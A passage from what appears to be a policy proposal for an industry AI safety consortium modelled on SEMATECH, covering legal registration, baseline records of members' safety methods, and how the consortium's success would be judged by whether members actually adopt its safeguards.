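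The members would register the venture under the 1984 law and ask the Justice Department for a business review before they began. They would also need a record of which safety methods each already used, since SEMATECH's evaluators never had a reliable baseline. The facility could keep that record confidential and publish only the changes.

After two years, adoption would matter more than the other four signs. The members could pay their dues, lend good engineers and send every model for testing, and still release models with the same safeguards as before. Published papers and meetings would not count. If companies outside the consortium adopted its methods as quickly as the members did, safety would benefit, but the members would have less reason to renew. The review would come a year before the dues commitment ended, leaving time to change the rules or close the consortium.
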